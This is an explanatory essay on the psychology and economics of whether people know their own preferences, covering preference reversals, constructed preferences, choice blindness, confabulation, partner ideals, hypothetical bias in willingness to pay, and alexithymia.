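If people tend to doubt the choices they get wrong, they have some self-knowledge even when they choose badly, because they can tell when they don't know what a gamble is worth to them. Not knowing this doesn't mean they are out of touch with their feelings. Someone can know exactly how pleased they would be to win $100 and still struggle to put a price on a 10% chance of it. Doubt also doesn't always mean that a choice is wrong, since someone might agonise between two gambles because they are almost equally good.

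### Is there a true preference underneath?

Economists disagree about how to interpret choices that people would revise. Traditionally, they have inferred that people prefer what they choose. The Caltech article *Mistakes and rethinking behavioral economics* quotes Nielsen as saying it "sounds crazy" to tell someone who picked apples that they actually like oranges more. But many economists who advise on policy now make similar claims. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, for example, want policies to make people better off "as judged by themselves", and they attribute many choices to failures of attention or self-control. To apply this standard, economists try to work out what a person would prefer without these errors, a process called preference purification.

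Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object that purification assumes there is a rational agent inside each person. As Beck (2022) explains in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, they think purification makes sense only if part of the mind produces consistent preferences, which the rest of the mind then distorts. If so, economists could in principle remove the distortion and recover the original preferences. But no plausible psychological theory says that people contain such an agent, so there may be no original preferences to recover.

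Daniel Hausman agrees that there is no inner rational agent but denies that purification needs one. He describes a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges harm it, and regrets them immediately afterward. When she picks cake over fruit, Hausman thinks it is uncontroversial that she would prefer the fruit if she were fully rational. An observer can work this out from her other attitudes without knowing what mental process produced them.

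This is convincing about the woman with the cake, because she has already sided with one desire against the other. As with the unwilling addict, a friend can learn which desire she disowns by listening to her. The Allais choices are harder, because when Savage first made them, he felt no regret that could guide an observer. A friend who knew that he accepted the axiom could have told him that he had to give up Gamble 1, Gamble 4 or the axiom, but not which.

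Beck proposes defining purified preferences as those a person would have if their attitudes were coherent. This avoids assuming an inner agent, since the definition doesn't depend on how the preferences came about. But the flat hunter can't tell from coherence alone which of her three choices to change. Dietrich and colleagues similarly argue that economists who hope to correct people's choices from outside must find out which preference is mistaken, not just find an inconsistency.

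The revision experiments avoid this problem by letting participants decide what to change. A participant who changes a choice for their own reasons can fairly be said to have corrected a mistake by their own standards. But the experiments can't show whether the participant discovered what they had preferred all along or changed their mind. Savage seems to have been unsure about this in his own case. He wrote that when he saw that three of his preferences ran in a circle, he would find that at least one was "not a preference at all, at any rate not any more".

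Whether people uncover a preference or form a new one may not matter much if they want to know what they prefer now. If the flat hunter sees the napkin, thinks again and settles on C, she can know that she prefers C either way. The difference matters more to an adviser who wants to correct her choice without asking her, because only a preference she already has could justify the claim that she wanted C.

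The results for independence are a particular warning to such an adviser. In the laboratory, participants who had accepted the rule and broken it kept their original gambles 63% of the time, either by giving up the rule or by leaving the inconsistency alone. An adviser who switched their gambles to fit the rule would usually have made a change they had just declined to make. Some participants were probably tired, but others may have felt as Savage did about Gamble 4, which still attracted him after he had decided against it.

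## Whether preferences exist before the question is asked

Savage suspected that one of his preferences had not really been a preference. Many psychologists suspect the same of a large share of the preferences people report. They think people often have no preference between two options until someone asks, and then form one that depends partly on how the question is asked. If these psychologists are right, the job candidate who can't say which offer they prefer may have no existing preference to discover.

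If a preference doesn't exist until someone asks about it, that threatens self-knowledge more than irrationality does, because nobody can know a preference they don't have. The man who ignores Tuesdays can still know his strange preference because he already has it.

### What it means to construct a preference

Psychologists often use a joke about three baseball umpires to explain the idea that preferences may not exist until someone asks about them. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, takes the joke from a 1990 article by Tversky and Thaler. The first umpire says he calls the pitches as he sees them. People might read their preferences this way, with some error, as they read a thermometer. The second says he calls them as they are, and people might know their preferences directly, as they know the multiplication table. The last says "they ain't nothing till I call them", and people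 might form their preferences only when asked. Tversky and Thaler thought the evidence fitted this last view best.

Slovic applies this to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. He draws on John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson, who describe people as adaptive decision makers. On their account, people have several ways of reaching a decision and use different ones depending on the task, rather than looking up the answer on a master list.

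The flat hunter could compare two flats in many ways. She could ignore whatever they have in common, take the one that does better on the feature she cares about most, or start from the rent and adjust for everything else. If she were still torn, she might remember that one flat is near her sister's and let that decide it. These methods can lead to different flats, and she would probably use a quicker one if the agent's office closed in ten minutes than if she had the weekend to think. So the flat she ends up preferring may depend on how much time she had.

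The main evidence that people construct preferences when asked, rather than already having them, is that different ways of asking often give different answers. Economists traditionally assume that the way of asking makes no difference, which they call procedure invariance. Weight has this property. Someone can compare two stones on a balance or weigh each one separately, and good scales will show the same stone to be heavier.

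### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The classic demonstration comes from Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They paired bets like these:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of winning $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of winning $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

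The expected value of a bet is what it would pay on average over many plays. For the long shot it is 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94, almost the same as for the other bet.

In the first experiment, 173 male students chose between the bets in six such pairs. After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Anyone who prefers the safe bet should presumably ask more for it. But when the students had chosen the safe bet, they asked more for the long shot 83% of the time. When they had chosen the long shot, they asked more for the safe bet only 6% of the time.

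Students rated the strength of each preference from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). After choosing a safe bet, they gave an average rating of 3.10 when they later reversed and 3.06 when they didn't, so indifference alone doesn't explain the reversals.

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether the students had real preferences but reported them carelessly. Their model assumed that each person has one true preference and sometimes misreports it when choosing or pricing. In the version that came closest to fitting the data, both kinds of reversal should have been equally common, but one was far more common than the other.

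The researchers also ran a version designed to make people careful. Fourteen students played the bets on a roulette wheel for real money. They made each choice and named each price three times, and before the last round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers. The selling rules made it in their interest to name exactly what each bet was worth to them. Even so, six of the fourteen asked more for the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet, and five others sometimes did.

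An interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic shows how steady these answers could be. Three times in a row, one student chose a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600. He valued the safe bet at 400 points each time, but the long shot at 500, then 650, then 550. When Lichtenstein asked if he was satisfied with his bids and choices, he said "Yeah".

He could have been exploited much as the flat hunter was. An experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550 points, let him swap it for the safe bet, and buy that back for 400. He would be 150 points poorer without playing either bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic explained this trap to students who were reluctant to change their answers. Of the 11 they interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing about the trap, and two refused to change anything. One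 student said he had used "two different models" and wouldn't change them.

In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment at a Las Vegas casino and found that gamblers showed the same effect as students. For one pair of bets, Slovic reports, the gamblers chose each bet about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot.

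Economists were sceptical. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) wrote that they had designed their experiments "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They drew up 13 possible objections, including that participants might behave oddly because psychologists were running the study. The reversals persisted even when they paid people for careful answers, let them say they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions.

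### Why prices favour the long shot

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people price a bet by starting with the prize and working downwards. The adjustment should be tiny for a 99% chance of $4 but large for a 33% chance of $16, and people don't adjust enough. In the first experiment, prices for the safe bets averaged 7 cents below expected value, while prices for the long shots averaged $3.56 above it. People have no such starting point when they choose between two bets, so they give more weight to the chance of winning.

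In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) tested whether preference reversals come from the prices people put on bets. Suppose someone chooses a safe bet over a long shot, but values the safe bet at $4 and the long shot at $6. The researchers could then offer a choice between $5 and each bet. If the person takes the $5 over the long shot, they have overpriced the long shot. If they prefer the long shot to $5, and $5 to the safe bet, their choices run in a circle like the flat hunter's. Only 10% of the reversals came from circular choices, while nearly two-thirds came from overpricing the long shot alone.

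Tversky and colleagues favour an explanation called scale compatibility. When people have to answer in dollars, they give more weight to the features of a bet already in dollars. If this is right, there should be fewer reversals when the prizes aren't money. Slovic describes a study that tested this with prizes such as a dinner for two or a week's cinema pass, and the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. The explanation also predicts reversals when no gamble is involved. Offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% of people chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher cash value on the later one.

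Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, proposed that choosing has its own bias, because people give more weight to the most important feature when they choose than when they adjust one option to match another. In one of their problems, two road safety programmes differed in cost and in how many lives they saved. When people were asked to choose, 67% took the more expensive programme, which saved more lives. Other people saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in the figure that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their figures implied that only 4% of them would have chosen the expensive programme. People who choose that programme have a good reason that is easy to defend to others, which is that it saves more lives, but people filling in a number have to decide how much money a life is worth.

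Slovic warns that "overpricing" means only that a price is too high compared with a choice. The choice could just as easily misrepresent what the person cares about, so it would be a mistake to treat people's choices as their true preferences and their prices as errors.

Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) offer a less radical account of some reversals. They compared prices with ratings of how attractive a bet is, and found that under certain conditions people seemed to use the same underlying values for both but combine them differently. For ratings, people added the value of the chance to the value of the prize, and for prices they multiplied them. Take a 90% chance of $10 and a 30% chance of $35, and count each $100 as 1:

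- Adding gives 0.9 + 0.10 = 1.00 for the likely prize and 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65 for the unlikely one.
- Multiplying gives 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.09 for the likely prize and 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105 for the unlikely one.

The person's ranking changes even though their view of the chances and prizes does not. If this is what happens, there is something stable for them to know, much as the flat hunter knows how much she cares about rent and commuting. But their overall preference isn't stable, because they form it only when they combine the values, and they can do that in more than one way.

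### Arbitrary numbers and orderly prices

Preference reversals show that the type of question matters. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec argued in 2003 that even an irrelevant number can help determine what people think something is worth. They showed business students products including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. The students turned the last two digits of their social security number into a dollar price, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay.

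In one experiment, Ariely and his co-authors asked students whether they would buy various items at a price equal to the last two digits of their Social Security number, and then asked the most they would pay. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered about $16. Yet almost all of them offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for a rare wine than for an ordinary one. In other experiments, people said how much they would need to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. The starting number affected how much they asked for, but they still asked for more when the noise lasted longer. The researchers called this pattern coherent arbitrariness, because the prices are consistent with one another but their general level depends on an arbitrary starting number.

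Later studies found much smaller effects. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found that arbitrary numbers had a very weak effect on prices for ordinary goods and none on prices for gambles. In 2014, Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated one of the noise experiments and found a much smaller effect that was not statistically significant. A 2021 meta-analysis by Li, Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides found a moderate average effect across many studies. It now seems unlikely that a random number normally more than triples what people will pay for a keyboard.

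Even given the original results, the students could know a good deal about their own preferences, such as that they wanted the keyboard more than the trackball and that they would rather not hear the noise. They seemed not to know how much money getting the keyboard or avoiding the noise was worth to them. That is harder to know, because what a person should pay for a keyboard depends on everything else they could do with the money.

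### The order of the reasons

Query theory is an attempt to explain how people put a preference together. Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan developed it to explain why people who own something, such as a mug, usually demand more to give it up than other people will pay to get it. It describes a series of steps:

1. The person breaks the question into smaller ones, such as "Why would I want this mug?" and "Why wouldn't I want it?"
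2. They answer these one at a time, by searching their memory.
3. The question they start with produces more reasons, partly because the reasons they have just thought of make it harder to think of opposing ones.
4. They form a preference from the reasons they have found.

The situation influences which question people consider first. An owner thinks first about what is good about the mug, and a buyer about why they could do without it. Both might know the same facts about mugs and still put different prices on it.

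To test this, researchers ask people to list their thoughts as they decide. They then measure how early the favourable thoughts come:

score = 2 × (median position of unfavourable thoughts − median position of favourable thoughts) / number of thoughts

If someone lists two points in favour of the mug and then two against, the median positions are 1.5 and 3.5, and the score is 2 × (3.5 − 1.5) / 4 = 1. The reverse order gives −1. In the original research, sellers scored 0.62 and buyers 0.26, so sellers tended to think of the good points earlier than buyers did.

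People might still have settled on a price first and then thought of reasons for it. This is a serious worry, since people in choice blindness experiments readily give reasons for choices they never made. But Johnson and his colleagues also told people which question to answer first. When owners began with the drawbacks and buyers with the attractions, the gap between their prices shrank or disappeared. This is hard to explain if the reasons came only after the price.

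For someone who already feels irrational, the order of the questions could matter a great deal. If the trainee solicitor begins by asking what is wrong with her for dreading work, she may find plenty of answers and have trouble remembering what she dislikes about the job. If she started with the dread, she might come up with a different preference. She would then know not to trust either answer too much, since starting with the dread isn't necessarily more accurate.

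### Preferences that people discover

After failing to eliminate preference reversals, Plott later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis to reconcile them with economic theory. According to this hypothesis, people have consistent preferences but need practice to find out what they are. Their first answers in an unfamiliar situation are impulsive. With repetition, feedback and a reason to take care, their choices become stable and begin to reflect what they want.

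Some evidence supports him. Slovic reports that two pairs of researchers eventually eliminated reversals in experimental markets, where people made the same decisions repeatedly and paid heavily for inconsistency. One of these studies was published as Cox and Grether's *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1996). Collins and James (2015) describe its result more cautiously, saying that reversals became less frequent. But Slovic also mentions an earlier experiment in which people traded bets and reversals still appeared.

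People can become consistent without discovering a preference. Someone who loses money whenever their prices and choices disagree will learn to make them agree, and could do this by changing either one. Plott's hypothesis would have stronger support if people who started from different numbers ended up with the same prices. Ariely and his co-authors ran auctions to test this. Bids within each auction became similar, but groups that had started from different numbers kept bidding different amounts. Later studies have found a much smaller effect of arbitrary numbers, so this result needs repeating before it counts for much against Plott.

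Itamar Simonson, who studies consumer choice, accepts that people construct many preferences. In a 2008 article, he argued that they also have inherent preferences, which are dispositions to like or dislike things, including things they have never come across, such as products that nobody has invented yet. The example in his title is a "medium" pillow. A shopper might pick it just because it is between the soft and the firm, and would have picked a different one from a different range, but whether the shopper's neck hurts in the morning doesn't depend on the range in the shop.

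This seems right about pillows, but it presents the opposite problem for self-knowledge, because if the preference was there all along, the shopper had it in the shop without knowing it. Marcus's person who pursues philosophy when poetry would have suited them better is in the same position. Thinking harder may not help either of them much, because they lack experience. A disposition to enjoy something is less than an overall preference, but Simonson is right that there can be a fact about what would suit people before they ask.

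### What a person with a constructed preference can know

There are several ways to interpret someone like the student who always chose the safe bet but always priced the long shot higher.

Perhaps he had one way of choosing between the two bets and another way of pricing them, but no underlying ranking. If so, "I prefer the safe bet" was false, even if he said it sincerely. He could still know that he wanted more points rather than fewer, and that he disliked losing. Once he noticed the conflict, he could also know how he would answer each question and that he had no settled view about which bet was better.

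People may instead form a preference when someone asks, and keep it afterwards. The job candidate might finally settle on the hospital, tell their parents, and start looking at flats nearby. They now prefer the hospital, and they know it because they have just made up their mind. They know it even though they would have preferred the other job if a friend had asked about it differently. Luck affected which preference they formed, not whether they reported it correctly. If they had come to prefer the other job, they would have said so, unlike someone who answers by tossing a coin.

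The candidate can't learn in this way whether they had the preference last week or will have it next month. Hill (2008), in *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)*, accepts that people may have a complete ranking when they choose, but thinks it belongs to that context and will almost certainly change. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students show the risk of assuming that a preference will last, since the prices they set didn't follow a preference they had called strong about an hour earlier.

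A third possibility is that people have partial rankings, and the context fills the gaps. Slovic quotes the psychologist David Krantz, who suggested that people's rankings may be incomplete because they have many goals that can't be measured against one another. This fits the design of the experiments, in which Lichtenstein and Slovic deliberately paired bets that were almost equal in expected value. If the long shot had offered a 33% chance of winning $1, hardly anyone would have asked a higher price for it than for the safe bet. So the students may have had firm preferences among most bets but none between the paired ones. On this interpretation, people can know the settled parts of their rankings and can sometimes know where the gaps are.

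The partial ranking seems to be the best general account. It explains why the wording of a question can change some answers and not others, and it allows for people filling a gap and sticking with the result. But people don't always notice the gaps. The job candidate feels torn, but most of the students never described a preference as slight. Someone who says "I prefer this one" may be right about their preference at that moment but wrong to think they had it all along.

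### Pain, ice cream and wetlands

Some preferences clearly exist before anyone asks about them. People who touch a hot pan would rather not be in pain, however the question is worded. They don't need to construct that preference, although they might have to construct an answer if someone asked how much they would pay to avoid a minute of the pain.

Ice cream is mostly like this too. Ash has presumably eaten a lot of it and may have preferred pistachio to mint for years. If so, Ash can know this without asking the same question in five different ways, having already tested the answer many times by eating ice cream. Between pistachio and hazelnut, Ash may have no fixed ranking, and the answer may depend on the weather or on which tub is nearer. With a flavour Ash has never tried, there may be a preference to discover, as with Simonson's pillow.

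The price of a wetland is at the other extreme. To decide whether a wetland is worth protecting, economists sometimes ask the public how much they would pay to protect it, a method called contingent valuation. Most people have never bought anything like a wetland. Slovic describes an experiment in which people compared cleaner air with a better computer. In 41% of cases, they chose the cleaner air, which is the nobler choice, but put a higher price on the computer, whose cost is much more familiar.

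Someone who names $30 for the wetland may know that they want it protected and that it matters more to them than a new car park. But they probably had no figure in mind before the survey asked for one. Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic therefore recommended that survey designers work as architects rather than archaeologists, helping people to go through what they care about and build a value they can defend. This is open to abuse, since designers may steer people towards the designers' own views. But a survey that only asks for a number also influences the answer, without anyone checking how. People who judge the outputs of AI models may be in a similar position, if they have no view about an answer until they have to rate it.

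People can construct preferences without being irrational. Lichtenstein and Slovic pointed out that a rough method of pricing bets saves effort, and that the world, unlike their experiments, isn't usually designed to exploit it. Hill argues that it is often rational not to have a complete ranking, though she doesn't excuse everything. Someone who likes a treatment when told it cures 80% of patients, but dislikes it when told it fails to cure 20%, has made a mistake, because the two descriptions mean the same thing.

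According to Slovic, the philosopher Douglas MacLean argued that if patients form their preferences between treatments while the doctor is explaining the options, the doctor can't simply provide information. The doctor is helping to create the preference, and should do so consciously, without dominating the patient. Slovic suggests that the doctor and patient could discuss the possible reasons for each treatment until the patient finds the case for one convincing. She would then know which treatment she preferred, even if she might have come to prefer the other with a different doctor.

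## What people get wrong about their own preferences

Once the patient has settled on a treatment, she might know that she prefers the tablets but be mistaken about what convinced her. She might also expect to be glad of her choice in a year and turn out to hate taking the tablets.

Psychologists have plenty of evidence that people make mistakes about themselves. Much of it is about why people chose as they did or how well they can predict their own reactions, but writers often cite it as proof that people don't know what they want.

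### Reasons for choosing

In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose between four identical pairs of nylon stockings. *Stranger than Fiction*, an article on everyday confabulation, reports that the shoppers tended to prefer the pair furthest to their right but didn't mention its position when they explained their choices. In the original figures, 40% chose that pair and 12% chose the one on the far left. When Nisbett and Wilson asked whether the position could have made a difference, nearly everyone denied it. Psychologists call such explanations confabulation, because the person doesn't know the answer but gives one anyway, without intending to deceive.

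The shoppers were wrong about why they chose a pair, but it is less clear that they were wrong about anything else. A shopper who said she liked the last pair best may really have liked it best while she was holding it, even if she would have said the same about any pair in that position. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accept, in a passage quoted in *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports*, that a person's knowledge of their own emotions, evaluations and plans is "at least quantitatively superior to that of observers".

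Wilson later found that looking for reasons can change what people choose. In a 1993 study, he and his colleagues let students pick a poster to take home. Some first wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. These students were more likely than the others to pick a humorous poster instead of a reproduction of a painting, and three weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice. Wilson argued that people focus on the reasons that are easy to put into words. It is easier to say why a joke is funny than why a Monet is appealing, so the students talked themselves into liking the humorous poster, and that liking later faded.

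If this is right, the students who wrote down reasons knew which poster they preferred when they chose it, but were wrong about how long the preference would last. This could be a problem for anyone who has learned to distrust wants they can't justify.

Both of these studies are old and small, and they don't tell us how often people get their reasons wrong. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) measured this more systematically. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, which differed in nine features such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. They then said how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers compared these answers with the weights that best explained each person's choices.

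The average correlation between the two sets of weights (1 would be a perfect match) was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films. About half the people choosing homes had an easier task, because they seemed to rely on a single feature and only had to name it. Without them, the correlations for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82. Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to guess the result for homes. The average guess was 0.44, and senior faculty guessed lowest.

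People might estimate the weights behind their decisions by looking back over their choices, as an outsider would. To test this, the researchers showed each person's choices to a stranger and paid the stranger for estimating those weights accurately. The strangers' correlations were lower than people's own by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. So people seem to have had some information about their own choices that an observer lacked, although this doesn't show whether they got it by introspection.

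Participants were worse at describing how they had combined the features, for example whether they had ignored all but the most important one. Between 35% and 47% described their method completely correctly, compared with the 17% expected by chance.

These results are compatible with the stockings experiment. Morris and colleagues listed the features on the screen, told people to pay attention to how they were choosing, and asked only about features on the list. People can know how much they care about the things they are considering and still miss an influence they aren't considering, such as which pair is on the right. The flat hunter could judge well how much the commute matters to her without noticing that she favours whichever flat she saw last.

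### Defending a choice they didn't make

Experiments on choice blindness challenge people's knowledge of their preferences more directly. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but sometimes used sleight of hand to swap in the other one. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants objected to only 13% of the swaps at the time. The rest of the time, they seemed to accept a face they had just rejected, and explained why they had picked it.

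Researchers have since repeated the experiment in several forms. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes a study of 32 people in Singapore, and *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* covers younger participants. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* compares sad faces with neutral ones. The table shows how many swaps people noticed or, in some cases, the number of participants.

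| | Objected at once | Noticed, counting later reports |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, Singapore (*Manipulation Detection*) | 17% | 75% of participants noticed at least one |
| Adolescents (*Self-Relevance*) | 10–11% | 55–58% |
| Older children choosing toys (*Self-Relevance*) | 52–63% | 57–73% |
| Neutral faces (*Sad Facial Expressions*) | – | 34% |
| Sad faces (*Sad Facial Expressions*) | – | 18% |
| Faces (Grassi and colleagues) | 60% | 72% |
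| Colour photographs (Grassi and colleagues) | 56% | 92% |

The rates vary so much that 13% can't be a general measure of how well people keep track of their choices. Many people also notice a swap and say nothing. Grassi and colleagues tested this by measuring participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, and by later asking them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet. Pupils widened after swaps even when people hadn't objected. People later identified 83% of the photograph swaps they had let pass, but only 29% of the face swaps.

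When Grassi and colleagues asked people in the photograph experiment why they had kept quiet about the swaps, some said they thought they had pressed the wrong key, and others had assumed the swaps were part of the experiment. One person was visibly surprised by the first two swaps but still gave reasons for the wrong picture.

Only the experiment with faces was about people's own preferences. In the other one, participants guessed which photograph had received higher ratings in a competition. So the 29% figure matters more here, but it is probably too low. Participants later identified only 53% of the face swaps they had objected to out loud, which they had certainly noticed. If they were equally good at remembering swaps they noticed but didn't mention, then after allowing for wrong guesses, they had noticed roughly half of the swaps they didn't mention. That would leave about a fifth of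 all face swaps unnoticed.

Someone might miss a swap because they hardly preferred one face to the other. This fits the evidence that people objected less often when the two faces were similarly attractive, or when they had been less confident about their choice. People may also have forgotten which face they picked, since strangers' faces are hard to remember. Someone who forgets a choice could still have known exactly what they preferred when they made it.

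These experiments show that people can give fluent reasons for a choice they never made, which is the same kind of mistake the shoppers made about the stockings. They are much weaker evidence that people were ignorant of a preference they had, because the researchers treat the original choice as what the person preferred and then test whether the person recognises it. If participants had been wrong about which face they found more attractive, accepting the other one might even be a correction.

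### Altered political opinions

People can also miss changes to their political answers, even though they should find it easier to remember whether they support a tax than which of two strangers they liked. Before the Swedish election of 2010, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg surveyed voters about issues that divided the two main coalitions. They secretly altered the answers to put each voter in the opposite camp, then asked the voters to explain the altered answers. The voters noticed no more than 22% of the alterations, and 92% of the voters accepted a summary score that misrepresented their politics.

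But people who accept an altered answer may still have some idea what they think. In an Argentine study, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, people were less confident about altered answers even when they hadn't objected to them. Unlike the Swedish researchers, the Argentine team found no change in how people intended to vote. Grassi and colleagues cite studies in which people were more likely to notice a change to an answer they felt strongly about. In the experiments with adolescents, making a choice more personally relevant didn't make them more likely to notice a change, so already having a firm view may matter more than the importance of the question.

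Some people later shift towards an answer they accepted by mistake. In a 2014 study by Johansson, Hall and their colleagues, people who had accepted the wrong face as their choice were more likely to choose it when they saw the pair again. Strandberg and his colleagues reported in 2018 that people's political attitudes had moved towards the false answers, and that some of the change remained a week later. The change was larger when people had argued for the false answer. Other researchers have not found such changes.

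People whose opinions have moved in this way can still report their current opinions correctly, like anyone who has just formed a preference. But they mistakenly think they have always held these opinions.

### Ideal partners and real ones

People can also know what they like now but be bad at predicting what they will like. One example is the list of qualities they say they want in a romantic partner. *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching* (Eastwick, Sparks et al., 2024) tested such lists with 10,358 people in 43 countries. Participants rated how much they wanted each of 35 traits in an ideal partner, then rated a real person on the same traits and said how they felt about that person romantically.

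Participants liked someone more the closer that person came to the ideal they had listed. When the match was better by one standard deviation, a measure of how much people typically differ, their feelings were more positive by 0.37 standard deviations. But nearly everyone wants a partner who is kind and honest, so a partner with these traits will match almost any list, and this result alone doesn't show whether matching a participant's own list makes a difference.

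The researchers compared each person's ideals with the average. For example, someone might want humour more than most people do and have an unusually funny partner. This kind of match had an effect of 0.19, so it accounted for only about 4% of the differences in people's feelings. The effect fell to 0.11 when the researchers also took into account how well the partner matched the average ideal.

People's stated preferences for single traits barely predicted their feelings about partners. If people know how much they value ambition, a partner's ambition should affect the feelings of those who say they want it more than the feelings of those who don't. Across the 35 traits, the average size of this effect was 0.04, and a study would need about 4,500 people to have a good chance of detecting it. The largest effect was 0.13, for religiousness.

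Some people may adjust their ideals to fit the partner they already have, which would make the match look better than it is. Eastwick and colleagues therefore followed a separate group for about three and a half months, during which some found a partner. The ideals they had stated beforehand predicted their feelings with an effect of 0.24, so people have some ability to predict whom they will like, but not much.

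People also seem to misjudge which traits matter to them. "A good lover" ranked 12th among the traits participants said they wanted, but was the best predictor of how they felt about someone. "Smells good" ranked 15th among stated preferences but 4th as a predictor, while "patient" fell from 10th to 18th. Men said they cared more about looks than women did, and women said they cared more about earning potential. But looks predicted men's feelings about as well as women's, and so did earning potential.

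These comparisons have a weakness, because the participants rated the other person's traits themselves. Being in love may lead someone to rate their partner as a good lover, in which case the trait would rank first without having caused the feeling. The rankings are also averages over thousands of people, so they don't show that any one person was mistaken.

People may know whom they love even when they failed to predict it. A woman may say for years that she wants someone calm and patient, then fall for a man who is neither. She might call this irrational because it conflicts with what she thought she wanted. But she may only have been bad at predicting her own feelings, and in that case falling for him is better evidence of her tastes than what she used to say she wanted.

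### What people say they would pay

Economists can test some predictions more directly by comparing what people say they would pay for something with what they pay when the money is real. The difference is called hypothetical bias. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) combined 77 studies and found that people overstated what they would pay by 21% on average. At that rate, someone who would really pay £20 for a lamp would say about £24.

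People can greatly overestimate what they would pay for something. Kanya et al. (2019) reviewed 50 papers and estimated that hypothetical payments were 1.79 times as large as actual ones, although the results varied widely between studies. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, an analysis of 87 studies in which economists asked people to value goods, puts the figure at about two. At that ratio, someone who says they would pay $30 to protect a wetland might actually pay $15.

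People probably overstate what they would pay partly because they predict their own behavior badly. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that people overstated more for expensive products. The two researchers had expected this because a budget only limits people who have to pay. But people may also exaggerate on purpose. Someone who wants a wetland protected has good reason to name a large sum if they think it will influence the decision and they won't have to pay it. So we can't use the gap between stated and real payments to measure how badly people know themselves.

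Someone who overstates everything by 21% can still know whether they prefer the lamp or the chair, because the order stays the same. Their ranking would be wrong only if they exaggerated more about one than the other, as people seem to do with expensive products.

Schmidt and Bijmolt found that people overestimate what they would pay when asked directly, but that the indirect methods many marketing experts recommend instead produce even higher estimates. With these methods, researchers offer people a series of imaginary choices between products with different features and prices, then calculate from the choices what each person would pay. In their full analysis, the bias was 10 percentage points higher with the indirect methods than with direct questions.

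People may know which of their predictions to doubt. According to *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, economists can reduce hypothetical bias by adjusting for how certain people say they are. This would not work if people were equally confident about their good and bad predictions.

### When feelings are hard to identify

Some people find it hard to identify and describe their emotions, and tend to focus on external events instead. Psychologists call this alexithymia, a term that the psychiatrist Peter Sifneos introduced in the 1970s. People with alexithymia may notice a tight chest without knowing whether they are frightened, angry or ill.

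Alexithymia is fairly common. In a Finnish study of 1,285 people from the general population, published in 1999, 13% had it (17% of men and 10% of women). Other surveys have found rates of around 10%. These rates depend on the cutoff researchers choose, because people have alexithymia to different degrees. Researchers also usually measure it with a questionnaire, so people who may be poor at recognising their feelings have to report how well they recognise them.

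This looks like the exception that Sasi made to his claim that people know what they feel. Someone who can't tell dread from indigestion lacks the evidence that Omar has when he notices the urge to play his game. But their reasoning could still be sound. They could have no false beliefs about the world, choose consistently and do whatever they judge best.

They could also know many of their overall preferences. A man with alexithymia might compare two flats on rent and travel time, decide he prefers the cheaper one, and be right about his preference. He would have more trouble with a question like Katherine's about having a second child, because answering it depends on noticing faint feelings.

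### Are people who feel irrational wrong more often?

None of these studies set out to compare people who feel irrational with people who don't, so they can't show whether a person who says "my choices make no sense" is more likely than other people to misreport a preference, invent a reason for it or overestimate what they would pay.

The closest evidence comes from Morris and colleagues, whose participants ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance in how accurately they described their own choices. To look for an explanation, the researchers measured reasoning ability, attention and experience with the kind of choice involved, and asked people how much insight they had into themselves. After correcting for the number of tests, they found that none of these measures predicted accuracy. In particular, people who felt they understood themselves well didn't describe their choices noticeably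 better than people who felt they didn't.

A person can feel irrational without feeling that they lack insight. Omar might think he understands himself all too well. But if a general sense of understanding oneself is such a poor guide to how accurate one's self-knowledge is, it would be rash to assume that a general sense of being irrational is a much better one.

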